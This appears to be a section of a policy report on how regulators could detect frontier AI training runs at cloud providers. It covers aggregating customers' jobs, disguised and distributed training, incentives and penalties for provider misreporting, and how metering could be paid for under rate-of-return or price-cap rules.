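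The second stage adds up each customer's jobs that might be training, including those at different providers. It adds jobs that run one after another, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere. It adds jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then combines both kinds and repeats the sums for every period between the start of the customer's first job and the end of the last. If the combined operations exceed the legal limit, or the combined rate exceeds the rate threshold, the method marks the customer for inspection.

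Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would spend more than about 18 months training a model, because its competitors would overtake it. They would therefore set the rate threshold so low that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to finish training.

### One customer with four jobs

A hypothetical customer tells three providers that it is running finished models. The legal limit is 10^26 operations, and the threshold for a single job is 10^24. A developer computing at the rate threshold of 10^18 operations per second would need 3.2 years to reach the limit.

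To set how much data two jobs must exchange to count as linked, Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a leading model by the number of updates in its training, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin. A model with 500 billion parameters occupies about 1 terabyte, so its copies would exchange about a million terabytes over a million updates. Dividing by 1,000 gives a threshold of 1,000 terabytes.

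The customer uses H100s at 40 per cent utilisation:

| Job | Provider | H100s | Days | Operations | Operations per second | Fast links | First-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,000 | 1–180 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^17 | Yes | Potentially training |
| 2 | B | 2,000 | 1–360 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^17 | Yes | Potentially training |
| 3 | C | 2,000 | 181–360 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^17 | Yes | Potentially training |
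| 4 | A | 50 | 1–360 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^16 | No | Non-training |

The second stage ignores job 4. Jobs 1 and 3 run one after the other, and together they stay below both the legal limit and the rate threshold. Jobs 1 and 2 run at the same time. Once they have exchanged 1,000 terabytes, the method adds them together, and their combined rate of 1.6 × 10^18 exceeds the threshold. The customer is now due for inspection, although all its jobs together total only half of 10^26 operations.

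How soon this happens depends on how the customer trains. If a million updates take 10^26 operations, each takes 10^20, or about a minute at the combined rate. Copies that exchange 1 terabyte after every update pass the data threshold within 18 hours. Newer training methods exchange data only once every 500 updates, so copies using them take about a year to pass it. A threshold of 100 terabytes would shorten that to five weeks, but the text needed to train such a model fills more than 100 terabytes, so a customer could exceed the threshold just by copying its dataset from one provider to another.

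The example also shows that the rate threshold alone would catch almost every customer that the legal limit would. A customer that reaches 10^26 operations in less than 3.2 years must have averaged more than 10^18 per second, so the legal limit only matters for slower projects. Only about 2,500 H100s are needed to reach that rate, and they cost some $44 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. A single job on 3,000 H100s would lead to an inspection without being added to any other job.

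Seferis and Fist think unnecessary inspections are affordable because only a few companies can pay for leading models. A threshold this low could cover many more companies. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that the United States had roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, enough for about 550 customers at the threshold at once. They expect at least 19.4 million by 2030, enough for about 7,700. A regulator could raise the threshold to about 5,300 H100s, to match the 18-month limit exactly, but this would only halve the number of possible customers and leave no safety margin.

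### What the method takes for granted

Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through ways to divide or disguise a run. They do not test it on real data, and they leave most of the thresholds for others to set. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model, that these providers record the necessary measurements and know who their customers are, and that they pool their reports with each other or through a regulator.

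The last two conditions do not hold at present. US providers have no general duty to verify their customers, and no law in force requires them to pool reports on customers' use. Without pooling, each provider in the example sees only an ordinary customer with 2,000 H100s.

The number of providers matters more than Seferis and Fist suggest. A provider that cannot host a whole run can still host a piece of one, and many more providers have 2,000 accelerators than have 50,000. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold just above the size of current models makes structuring impractical, because the next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute and a developer would have to divide its run among more than ten providers. This was a good argument for a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024, and it still applies to a run of 10^27. But a run of 3 × 10^26 would need only four providers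 to keep each piece below the limit. A fixed limit is therefore easier to evade for runs just above it than for much larger ones.

### Whether disguise can only add activity

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer cannot bring a training run below their thresholds by disguising it. They say the customer can add fake traffic or pointless calculations but cannot remove the operations, speed or bandwidth that training needs.

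The evidence supports them for total operations. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises slowed real training by 28 to 69 per cent. A customer using one would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours for the same training, so its bill would stand out more. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested did not slow the chips, but in small experiments the model needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to learn as much. The detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs over a day, with false alarms in 0.1 per cent of runs.

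The claim is weaker for speed. A customer can always stay under the rate threshold by training more slowly, so the threshold works only if nobody is willing to wait three years for a run to finish. Leaving chips idle part of the time also lowers the speed that a provider measures with chip counters. The provider should therefore calculate the rate from the number of chips and an assumed utilisation, which idling does not affect.

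The claim is no longer true for bandwidth, because developers have found ways to train with far less communication, for reasons unrelated to hiding. This matters little in the first stage, where a job with slow links can still exceed the other two thresholds. It matters more in the second stage, which uses the exchange of data to decide which simultaneous jobs belong together.

Even where the claim holds, only thresholds are protected. Adding activity to disguise a workload can still cause a classifier to misclassify it, because the classifier relies on the pattern of activity rather than the amount.

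### Reinforcement learning that looks like serving

During Beam's reinforcement learning, about four-fifths of the chips were generating attempts at tasks, which for a language model is the same work as answering users' questions. A provider that inspected those machines individually would correctly conclude that they were generating text. The declaration check in Kimpson's paper would not help with those chips either, because "generating text" would be a true declaration. The rhythm of training would probably also be fainter on the building's power meter, since only the remaining fifth of the chips would follow it.

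This was a minor problem when later training took a tiny share of the compute, but by 2026 later training could take most of the accelerator-hours, as it did for Beam. None of the four 2026 tests lists reinforcement learning among its jobs, so their accuracy figures do not cover what may now be the longest stage of training.

A provider could instead look at where the generated text goes. A company that serves customers sends the text out to the internet. In reinforcement learning, the text goes to the machines that update the model, and those machines regularly send back a new version. This loop should be visible in the provider's network records if all the machines are at one site, but how reliably a provider can recognise it still needs testing.

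Seferis and Fist's thresholds work better here than the classifiers because they do not depend on what the job looks like. Beam's 10,500 accelerators would exceed the rate threshold whatever they were doing. But any large service that answers users' questions would also exceed it, and the regulator would have to inspect those services as well or rely on what their operators declare.

### Training across distant sites

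*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant data centres, often because no single site has enough power. Google did this with Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their machines without anyone in charge.

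Both benefit from training methods in which each copy of the model works alone for many steps before exchanging results with the others, which can cut the number of exchanges by a factor of about 500. INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, was trained on machines on different continents that exchanged results every 38 minutes. A model of that size takes up about 20 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Sending that much every 38 minutes requires an average of 70 megabits per second, which a home fibre connection can carry. In 2025, models trained this way still performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size.

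By July 2026, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele judged that distributed training had matured rapidly since 2023. They wrote that until recently the most advanced models had to be trained at a single site, and recommended that Europe prepare to train models across several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious about how far the methods will scale, but warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

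Seferis and Fist discuss this problem, but the experiments they cite involved models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. They point out that a leading model would still exchange a lot of data after a thousandfold reduction, that the exchanges come at regular intervals, and that a training job normally has no reason to send data outside. The last point is weaker now that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to train across sites. Kryś and colleagues add that developers can vary the intervals. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the pieces of a run need to exchange almost nothing, for example if a developer can train parts of a model separately and join them at the end. Small experiments suggest this is possible, but nobody knows whether it works for the largest models.

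*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and claims that, with these methods, each machine's activity is indistinguishable from non-AI work. It offers no measurements, and the claim seems too strong. Making fewer exchanges changes the traffic between sites, but each chip still does the arithmetic of training. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, spreading disguised training over several GPUs in one machine did not help hide it, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. They did not test machines at separate sites.

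The distance between sites matters more to a regulator when the sites have different owners. If one provider owns them all, it can recognise the run fairly easily by comparing its own records, as Heim and colleagues note. If several providers are involved, each sees only a steady flow of data to an outside address, and only someone with all their reports can tell that the flows are connected. A reporting form should therefore ask for the size and destination of any large, sustained exchange with another data centre. If volunteers train a model on thousands of privately owned machines, there may be no provider to fill in the form.

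## Why a provider might misreport, and what penalties can do

Classifiers and running totals help an honest provider catch a dishonest customer, but they are little use against a provider that measures a customer's compute use correctly and then misreports it. A provider might misreport because customers dislike scrutiny and can switch providers, or because it owns part of the customer and profits when the customer's model is released sooner.

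### When honesty pays

Let G be what the provider gains by hiding or understating a customer's use, p the chance that the regulator finds out, and F everything the provider then loses, including fines, legal costs and other business. A provider that cares only about money will report honestly if

pF > G

Suppose a developer will sign a contract only if the provider does not report its compute use to the regulator, and the contract is worth $100 million to the provider after costs. If the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the penalty F must exceed $1 billion to deter the provider. At a 50 per cent chance, F must exceed $200 million, and at 1 per cent it must exceed $10 billion, which is more than many providers are worth.

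G is often smaller than the margin on the contract, because the customer might stay even if the provider reports it. If reporting carries a one-in-five chance of losing the customer, G is a fifth of the margin, or $20 million, and at 10 per cent detection F needs to exceed $200 million. This is a good reason to put the same reporting duty on every provider. A customer that any provider would report has no reason to leave, so G falls without a higher fine.

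### How present penalties compare

A fixed maximum fine is a poor deterrent to misreporting. California's limit of $1 million per violation, which applies to developers, would not deter a single violation worth $100 million, even if detection were certain.

The US export-control fine of up to twice the value of the transaction works better because it grows with the contract. Suppose the $100 million margin comes from a $400 million contract, and the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the whole contract as the transaction. The fine could then reach $800 million, and at that level misreporting would lose the provider money on average if p were above 12.5 per cent. This threshold is the same for any contract with a 25 per cent margin. But if the Bureau counted only one month of a two-year contract, the fine would be about $33 million, and misreporting would be profitable even if detection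 were certain. The fine applies only to breaches of the export rules, not to compute reporting in general.

Losing access to American chips is a much larger threat. A provider that earns $2 billion a year from new chips would lose $6 billion if it were cut off for three years. On paper, a 1.7 per cent chance of detection is then enough to deter it from misreporting to protect a $100 million contract.

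The provider may not believe the threat, though, because a government that cut off a large provider would also hurt the banks, hospitals and government departments that rent from the same data centres. If the provider thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the government would carry out the threat, the expected loss falls to $600 million and the necessary detection rate rises to about 17 per cent. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing compute providers, as some countries license operators of critical infrastructure, and making the licence or access to the newest chips depend on compliance. A licence would allow smaller penalties, such as a six-month ban on new customers above the reporting threshold. Such a ban would cost a provider less than losing its chips, but the threat would be much more believable.

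### What the simple model leaves out

Fines deter a company only up to the value of its assets. If a reseller has $30 million in assets and a 10 per cent chance of being caught, its expected loss from misreporting is at most $3 million, however large a fine the law allows. It therefore has no financial reason to turn down a dishonest gain above that amount. Regulators can ask such firms to post a bond, or hold their chip suppliers responsible for them. Prison terms also help, because a manager who signs a false report can still be imprisoned if the company is insolvent.

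Even in a solvent company, the person who gains from misreporting does not always bear the penalty. A sales manager may earn a bonus this year on a contract for which the company pays a fine four years later, after the manager has left. This is the reason for naming the officer who signs each return.

If a provider discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a fine three years away counts for about a quarter less than one today. But a provider that hides a long contract has to lie in every monthly return. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, the chance over two years is 38 per cent if the months are independent, which they often are not. If a false entry passes in February because nobody compares it with anything, it will probably pass in March for the same reason.

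Honest mistakes weaken deterrence too. Let e be the chance that the regulator wrongly punishes an honest provider. Honesty then costs eF on average, and the condition becomes

(p − e)F > G

If a provider that misreports has a 50 per cent chance of being fined (p) and an honest provider has a 20 per cent chance (e), the fine (F) must exceed $333 million to deter misreporting that would protect a $100 million contract. If honest providers were never fined, the threshold would be $200 million. With a $333 million fine, an honest provider would expect to lose $67 million, which might persuade it to stop serving large developers. Honest estimates of operations can differ by a factor of 1.4 or more, so a regulator should not fine a provider for a gap of that size. Accelerator-hours are a better basis for penalties, because providers bill for them and have no good excuse for getting them wrong.

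The inequality also assumes that the provider knows what it is hiding. A provider can avoid knowing by switching off its chip counters, so the regulator needs a separate penalty for missing records, large enough that failing to keep them costs the provider about as much as misreporting.

### How often the regulator checks

The value of p, treated as fixed so far, depends on what the regulator does. Suppose the regulator audits a share a of providers each year, and an audit finds a false report with probability d. Then p = a × d. If F is $1 billion, G is $100 million and d is 50 per cent, the regulator must audit more than 20 per cent of providers a year to deter misreporting.

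Honest reporting is hard to sustain. Once every provider is honest, audits find nothing, and a regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to stop them. Providers notice and start to cheat again. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its equilibrium, the regulator audits just often enough that providers gain nothing on average by cheating, and providers cheat just often enough that audits are worth their cost. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and has a 50 per cent chance of catching a false report, and each catch is worth $100 million to the public. Cheating then settles at 4 per cent, the rate at which an audit's expected benefit (4 per cent × 50 per cent × $100 million) equals its cost.

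Doubling the fine in this game halves the number of audits, to 10 per cent of providers, which saves the regulator money but leaves cheating unchanged at 4 per cent. The regulator can reduce cheating by committing to an audit rate in advance, for example through a statute that requires it to audit a quarter of providers every year whatever last year's audits found. p is then 12.5 per cent, and misreporting no longer pays.

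In a June 2025 report, the research organisation RAND used game theory to study how cloud providers detect large training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND's model shows that a developer could in theory hide the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by splitting it into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. RAND also points out that KYC checks do not depend on compute thresholds, because they use information about the user's identity and intentions. One sign it lists that might reveal an AI job is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total.

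On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a piece of 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 accelerator-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. A provider with a 25 per cent margin earns $3,500 from such a job. That is too little to give it a reason to tell a dangerous lie or to look closely at the job.

Suppose investigating a job costs $5,000, one such job in 100,000 belongs to a hidden run, and the regulator discovers one in ten failures to investigate. Investigating would save the provider money only if the fine exceeded $5 billion. Penalties are therefore a poor way to make providers examine small jobs. Automatically totaling each verified customer's compute use costs much less, and a developer would then need dozens of convincing false identities to hide a run.

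Seferis and Fist think providers may be willing to exchange key information with one another before any authority requires it. This is doubtful, because each provider would have to pay to collect and share the information, and might lose customers over it, while most of the benefit would go to the public.

### Making a confession cheaper than discovery

A regulator can also reduce the penalty for violators who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this option to the standard economic model of law enforcement, with environmental and safety rules in mind. Violators who come forward pay a smaller but certain penalty instead of risking a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell find that this saves the authority resources, because it does not have to detect those people, and reduces the risk they bear, because they know what they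 will pay.

Call the penalty for a confession R. To attract confessions, R must be smaller than pF, the expected cost of silence. To discourage the violation in the first place, it must be larger than G:

G < R < pF

Suppose F is $1 billion and p is 20 per cent, so a provider that stays silent pays $200 million on average. If R is $150 million, a provider that has already hidden the $100 million contract does better to confess, and one still deciding whether to hide it does better to report honestly. If the regulator set R at only $50 million, a provider could hide the contract, confess and keep $50 million.

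At 10 per cent detection, pF is exactly $100 million and no value of R fits. Self-reporting can therefore make a working system cheaper to run, but it cannot make a system work if false reports are unlikely to be detected.

Unlike deliberate misreporting, an honest error should cost a provider almost nothing if it corrects the error promptly and before the regulator has asked about the figure. Otherwise, the provider may be better off saying nothing. Suppose a provider finds in April that its March return left out 5,000 chips. If a correction sets off an investigation that costs it $3 million, and staying silent carries a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million fine, the provider saves about $1 million on average by staying silent. If a provider corrects the same kind of error every quarter, the errors are probably no longer honest.

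Confession also requires clear rules. Because lawyers contest the Bureau's reading of its 2023 rule, a provider with older remote-access business cannot easily tell whether it has anything to confess, and so can hardly compare R with pF.

### When fear produces too many reports

Raising the penalty for failing to report can make reports less informative, a problem economists have studied in banking. The government uses banks' reports of suspicious transactions to choose whom to investigate, and it can fine a bank that fails to report money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that if the fine is too high, banks also report transactions that are not very suspicious. The reports then contain less information, because the government relies on the banks' judgement to separate the worrying cases from the rest.

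The same thing could happen to a compute regulator that asks providers to report suspicious jobs. Suppose filing a report costs a provider $10,000 in staff time and customer goodwill, and the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a failure to report. The provider will file if

s × p × F > $10,000

where s is the chance, in the provider's own judgement, that the job is reportable. Imagine 1,000 large jobs. For 10 of them s is 50 per cent, for 90 it is 5 per cent, and for the remaining 900 it is 0.06 per cent, so that about 10 jobs in all really are reportable. The regulator has staff for 20 investigations and cannot tell from the reports which are the strongest.

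| Fine for not reporting | Provider reports jobs with s above | Reports filed | Reportable jobs among them | Found in 20 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| $10 million | 1% | 100 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| $200 million | 0.05% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 |

The highest fine brings in every reportable job and makes it very unlikely that the regulator will find one.

An earlier version of Takáts's paper recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Neither is easy to apply to compute. In the example, the fee would have to be nearly $2 million per report to offset the effect of a $200 million fine, and no provider would accept that. Cutting the fine to $1 million would restore useful reports but would not stop a provider from deliberately hiding a $100 million contract.

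The solution is to punish two failures differently. A provider that falsifies something it knows, such as the number of chips a customer had, should face a large penalty, while one that merely failed to become suspicious should face a small one. A regulator can also avoid much of the problem by asking providers to report usage above a fixed limit instead of suspicions, because a provider that over-reports accelerator-hours out of caution is reporting a false figure. Where judgement is unavoidable, the regulator can ask how strong each suspicion is and review the strongest first.

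Banking shows how large the volume of reports can get. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, according to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency. The number alone does not prove that they file too many, because nobody knows how many transactions were suspicious.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks does not always produce worthless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is encouraging for compute reporting, where inspectors would have far fewer firms to visit. It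 does not refute Takáts, whose argument concerns excessive fines. Fines for failing to report only give banks a reason to file more, whereas inspectors can also tell them when their reports are poor.

Another study of Italy, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues' *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (2022), is less encouraging. Its theoretical model shows that rules which let banks concentrate on the riskiest customers can force a choice between accurate reports and deterrence. A regulator may have to accept some unnecessary reports to deter the customers it worries about.

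### Two reports on the same job

A regulator can raise p without inspecting anyone by asking the provider and the developer separately for the same figure. Heim and colleagues propose something similar: using providers' customer records to validate what developers report about their own training runs.

Suppose the provider and the developer each gain $100 million if the run stays hidden, which requires both to understate it by the same amount. A party caught lying loses $200 million. If the two reports differ, the regulator investigates and identifies the false one 90 per cent of the time. If they match, it discovers a lie only 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected result in millions of dollars, for the provider and then the developer.

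| | Developer tells the truth | Developer understates |
|---|---|---|
| Provider tells the truth | 0; 0 | 0; −180 |
| Provider understates | −180; 0 | +80; +80 |

If the provider and the developer each expect the other to be honest, honesty is clearly the better choice, because a lone liar gains nothing and loses $180 million on average. The truth is also the easiest figure for them to agree on without talking. A provider that wanted to lie would have to guess whether the developer would report 3 million accelerator-hours or 4 million.

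Separate reports protect well against a lie by one party but only weakly against a joint lie, as the bottom right-hand cell shows. If the provider and customer agree on a false figure, both expect to gain $80 million, and each has good reason to keep to the agreement because backing out alone earns nothing. Agreeing on a figure would not be hard, since providers and large customers talk every day and already have a contract.

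Even when both parties report honestly, their reports are not independent if the developer copies its hours from the provider's invoice. The developer should instead take the figure from its own scheduling software, which records when each job started and on how many machines. It should also list its hours at each provider separately, so that the regulator can compare each figure with that provider's report.

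The regulator can try to break up an agreement by offering leniency to whichever party confesses first. Immunity alone is not enough in the example, because each party expects to gain $80 million by staying quiet. It starts to work if the chance of discovery rises above 50 per cent, or if each party fears that the other will confess first. A reward could work without either condition, but it would have to exceed $80 million, which is 40 per cent of the other party's $200 million penalty.

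It takes much less money to persuade an employee to come forward. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) examines financial rewards, paid from fines and recovered assets, for people who expose severe and long-lasting failures by banks to follow money-laundering rules. A tenth of a $200 million fine is $20 million, a small sum for a cloud company but enough to change an engineer's life. It is also hard to limit knowledge of false reporting on a large run to two or three people, because somebody has to change the billing records and engineers on both sides know how many machines were running. If 30 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of coming forward in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 26 per cent.

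### Providers with a stake in the developer

Many of the largest providers stand to gain more than the profit from renting out compute. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress in AI.

Ownership adds a term to G. If M is the provider's margin on the contract, α its share of the developer and D what the developer gains from hiding the run, then

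G = M + αD

Suppose M is $100 million and the developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model months earlier than the rules allow. An unconnected provider gains $100 million, so if 10 per cent of misreporting is detected, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter it. A provider that owns 27 per cent of the developer gains $640 million, so the penalty must exceed $6.4 billion. If one firm is both provider and developer, the rent is an internal payment, but the firm gains the full $2 billion and the penalty must exceed $20 billion. A part-owner also bears part of any fine on the developer, which helps a little, but for most companies the fines on developers now in law are much smaller than $2 billion.

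Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how close such ties can be. Under an agreement the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI undertook to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In the opinion article *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, Lee (2026) describes Microsoft's earlier commitment of $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it reportedly as credits for Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI spent the credits on training, and Microsoft recorded the use as cloud revenue. Lee cites a January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, which found similar patterns in Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic, including equity stakes, revenue sharing, and promises by developers to spend the money they received on the investor's cloud.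 Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips.

Lee's concern is that these arrangements exaggerate demand for computing. They also matter for reporting, because the same provider has a reason to show investors high use and regulators low use. Giving both accounts at once is risky when auditors check one of them. A regulator could therefore compare a provider's reports with its published revenue, although credits make the comparison rough, since the price of an hour may bear little relation to what an outside customer would pay.

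Close ties between a provider and a developer also make the threat of severe penalties less credible. As Lee notes, if Microsoft faltered, OpenAI would lose its supply of computing, and if OpenAI's growth stalled, Microsoft's cloud business would suffer. Suspending such a provider's licence might stop a leading developer's work and disrupt the stock market. A government would therefore be most reluctant to impose severe penalties on the providers with the most to gain from misreporting.

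Neither double reporting nor monitoring by the provider helps when the provider and the customer are the same firm. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer who hides training from the provider from a hardware operator who hides it from a regulator. They consider the operator harder to monitor in theory, but point out that training uses energy whoever owns the chips. It is therefore still possible to take measurements that do not depend on the operator's honesty, such as the building-level power readings that Kimpson and colleagues propose.

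The easiest remedy is disclosure. Lee wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to make cloud providers publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from companies in which they hold equity, debt or convertible securities. Lee thinks this would need only a new Commission rule, not an act of Congress. A compute regulator could use the figures to see which providers depend most on their own affiliates and audit those first. But a company-wide percentage would not show what each customer used, and privately owned providers might not have to publish it. A reporting form could include a direct question about any ownership, loan or revenue share between the filer and each large customer.

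Separating providers from developers goes further. Heim and colleagues propose rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest reasons to collude. If the provider sells its stake, α in the formula falls to zero. But separation would also deprive developers of a large source of funding, and it can't easily be applied to a company that built its data centres for its own models. Breaking up such companies just to improve their compute reports would be disproportionate, though a competition authority might have other reasons to do it.

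A less drastic option is to separate only the metering. A company could assign it to a unit that reports to the board's audit committee, with pay that does not depend on AI revenue and figures that the AI division cannot change. Banks and listed companies run their internal audits in a similar way. The unit's staff would still work for a company that profits from the model, so these providers would probably still need the extra outside scrutiny that Heim and colleagues call for. Regulators should audit an integrated provider more often than an independent one of the same size, and a regulator with few inspectors should start with the integrated providers.

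## Paying for metering: rate-of-return and price-cap rules

Independent metering units, chip counters, identity checks and stored logs all cost money. Under the reporting rules now in force, the firms that report pay for them. A regulator could instead set a fee that providers may charge for metering and reporting. It could also go much further and regulate the price of compute itself, as governments do with electricity. The fee matters more for reporting than the price of compute does, because it pays for the figures the regulator wants.

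Economists developed the main rules for setting such fees by studying telephone, water and electricity companies. None of the works cited below applies these rules to compute reporting, so the conclusions about metering fees are inferences from utility economics.

### Cost plus a permitted return

Rate-of-return regulation sets a firm's revenue to cover its audited costs plus a permitted return on its capital:

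revenue = operating cost + depreciation + s × K

K is the capital the provider has invested in metering equipment, and s is the permitted rate of return. Depreciation spreads the price of the equipment over the years it lasts. The return pays the lenders and shareholders who financed the equipment.

Suppose a provider supplies 500 million accelerator-hours a year, about what 57,000 accelerators deliver when rented around the clock. It has bought $40 million of metering equipment and writes this off over five years, so depreciation is $8 million a year. Staff, electricity and storage cost another $5 million a year. A permitted return of 9 per cent on the provider's capital adds $3.6 million. Its annual metering revenue is therefore $16.6 million, or 3.32 cents per accelerator-hour. This adds 1.7 per cent to the bill of a customer that pays $2 per accelerator-hour.

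The example keeps K at $40 million, but regulators usually allow a return only on the part of the equipment's cost that the firm has not yet written off. By the fifth year, K would therefore be $8 million and revenue about $13.7 million.

The fee is small because all customers share it. If only the customers large enough to appear in reports paid it, and they used a fifth of the hours, it would be 16.6 cents an hour, or 8 per cent of the rental price. Some of them might then switch to a provider in another country.

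The provider also forecasts the hours of use, and the regulator divides the revenue by that forecast to set the hourly fee. If the provider forecasts 450 million hours, the fee rises to 3.69 cents. If customers then use 500 million hours, the provider collects $18.4 million instead of $16.6 million. A fee per hour can therefore reward a provider for understating use, which is the error a compute regulator most wants to prevent. The regulator can avoid this by fixing the total revenue and lowering the next year's fee to return any excess.

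### Why extra equipment pays

Capital has a cost even if the provider uses its own money, because it could have invested that money elsewhere. If this cost of capital is r, the provider's profit after paying for its capital is

profit = (s − r) × K

With s at 9 per cent and r at 7 per cent, the provider makes a profit of $0.8 million a year on its $40 million. If it buys another $10 million of equipment that nobody needs, its annual revenue rises by $2.9 million: $2 million for depreciation and $0.9 million for the return. Its annual costs rise by only $2.7 million, so its profit rises by $0.2 million.

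Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, built the model behind this result and applied it to the US telephone and telegraph industry. They concluded that a monopoly with a limit on its rate of return uses too much capital relative to labour, so it does not produce its output at the lowest cost. This is now known as the Averch-Johnson effect.

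In metering, this leads providers to buy too many machines and hire too few investigators. Suppose a provider can check whether accounts share an owner by employing staff for $2 million a year or by buying a $12 million automated system that lasts five years. The system costs $3.24 million a year, including the cost of capital. Under the fee, the provider recovers the $2 million if it hires the staff but makes no profit. If it buys the system, it collects $3.48 million a year and makes $240,000. It will prefer the system, even though the staff cost less and may be better at spotting a shell company.

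*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, calls it a misunderstanding to think that a regulator can fix the problem by lowering s until it almost equals r. At a permitted return of 7.1 per cent, the useless $10 million purchase adds only $10,000 a year to profit, but the provider also has almost no reason to avoid it. At exactly 7 per cent, the provider makes zero profit whatever it buys. The notes add that regulators normally set s somewhat above r, because they cannot measure r precisely and a firm that earns less than r cannot finance its investments.

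The model also simplifies what regulators do. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* points out that it assumes the rate of return prompts regulators to act. Real regulators can also audit individual purchases and refuse to pay for useless ones. Delay also discourages overspending, because a firm that must wait two years for a higher fee bears the cost of new equipment in the meantime. The lecture notes describe the evidence for excess capital as broadly suggestive, but complicated by differences between the plants that researchers compare.

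A provider can gain much more by charging equipment to the wrong account than by buying useless equipment. Cloud operators already monitor their chips to find faults, as on Lablup's cluster. If a provider moves $10 million of monitoring equipment that it needed anyway into its metering account, its revenue rises by the same $2.9 million a year with no increase in its costs. This gain is more than 14 times the profit from buying useless equipment. The regulator should pay only for equipment that the provider would not have bought without the reporting duty, and have auditors examine shared systems first.

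Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated firm may expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, and so drive out competitors. A large provider might offer to meter smaller providers' customers below cost, because the extra equipment would raise its own permitted profit. Independent metering firms, which a regulator would probably trust more, could then struggle to compete.

### Capping the price instead

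In 1982 the British government was preparing to privatise British Telecommunications (BT), and the Department of Industry wanted to set maximum and minimum rates of return for it. The minister asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to evaluate this plan and a rival one. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that he disliked both. He adapted a condition from a planned BT bond, under which BT would have kept its price increases at least two percentage points below inflation. His report, *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (Littlechild, 1983), appeared in February 1983.

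A price cap of this kind sets the highest price a firm may charge:

new price = last year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

With inflation at 3 per cent and X at 5 per cent, the metering fee falls from 3.32 cents to 3.25 cents in the first year, and to 3.00 cents after five years at the same rates. If the provider's costs fall faster than the fee, the regulator does not lower the fee further until the next review, and the provider keeps the difference.

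The table shows how four decisions would change the provider's annual profit. It assumes that the regulator resets the cost-based fee every year and does not catch the provider padding its accounts.

| What the provider does | Cost-based fee | Price cap, until the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Buys $10 million of useless equipment | +$0.2 million | −$2.7 million |
| Charges $10 million of its other equipment to metering | +$2.9 million | No change |
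| Cuts $1 million of waste from operating costs | No change | +$1 million |
| Cuts $1 million from testing and repairing counters | No change | +$1 million |

A provider has less incentive to cut costs as the next price review approaches. If the regulator lowers the price to match the savings when a five-year cap ends, a provider that cuts $1 million from its yearly costs at the start of the cap keeps $5 million, but one that does so in the final year keeps only $1 million. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) describes how Alberta's regulator deals with this. For two years after a plan ends, a company may keep half of the extra return it earned during the plan, up to half a percentage point.

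The value of X depends on how fast the regulator expects the industry's productivity to grow compared with the rest of the economy. In practice the parties bargain over it. Littlechild reports that the Treasury wanted 3 to 5 per cent for BT, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They took about 15 months to settle on 3. The water companies of England and Wales needed so much investment that the government let their prices rise 3 to 7 per cent a year faster than inflation for the first five years. The first X for metering compute would be little better than a guess, because nobody has comparable experience with the cost of metering it.

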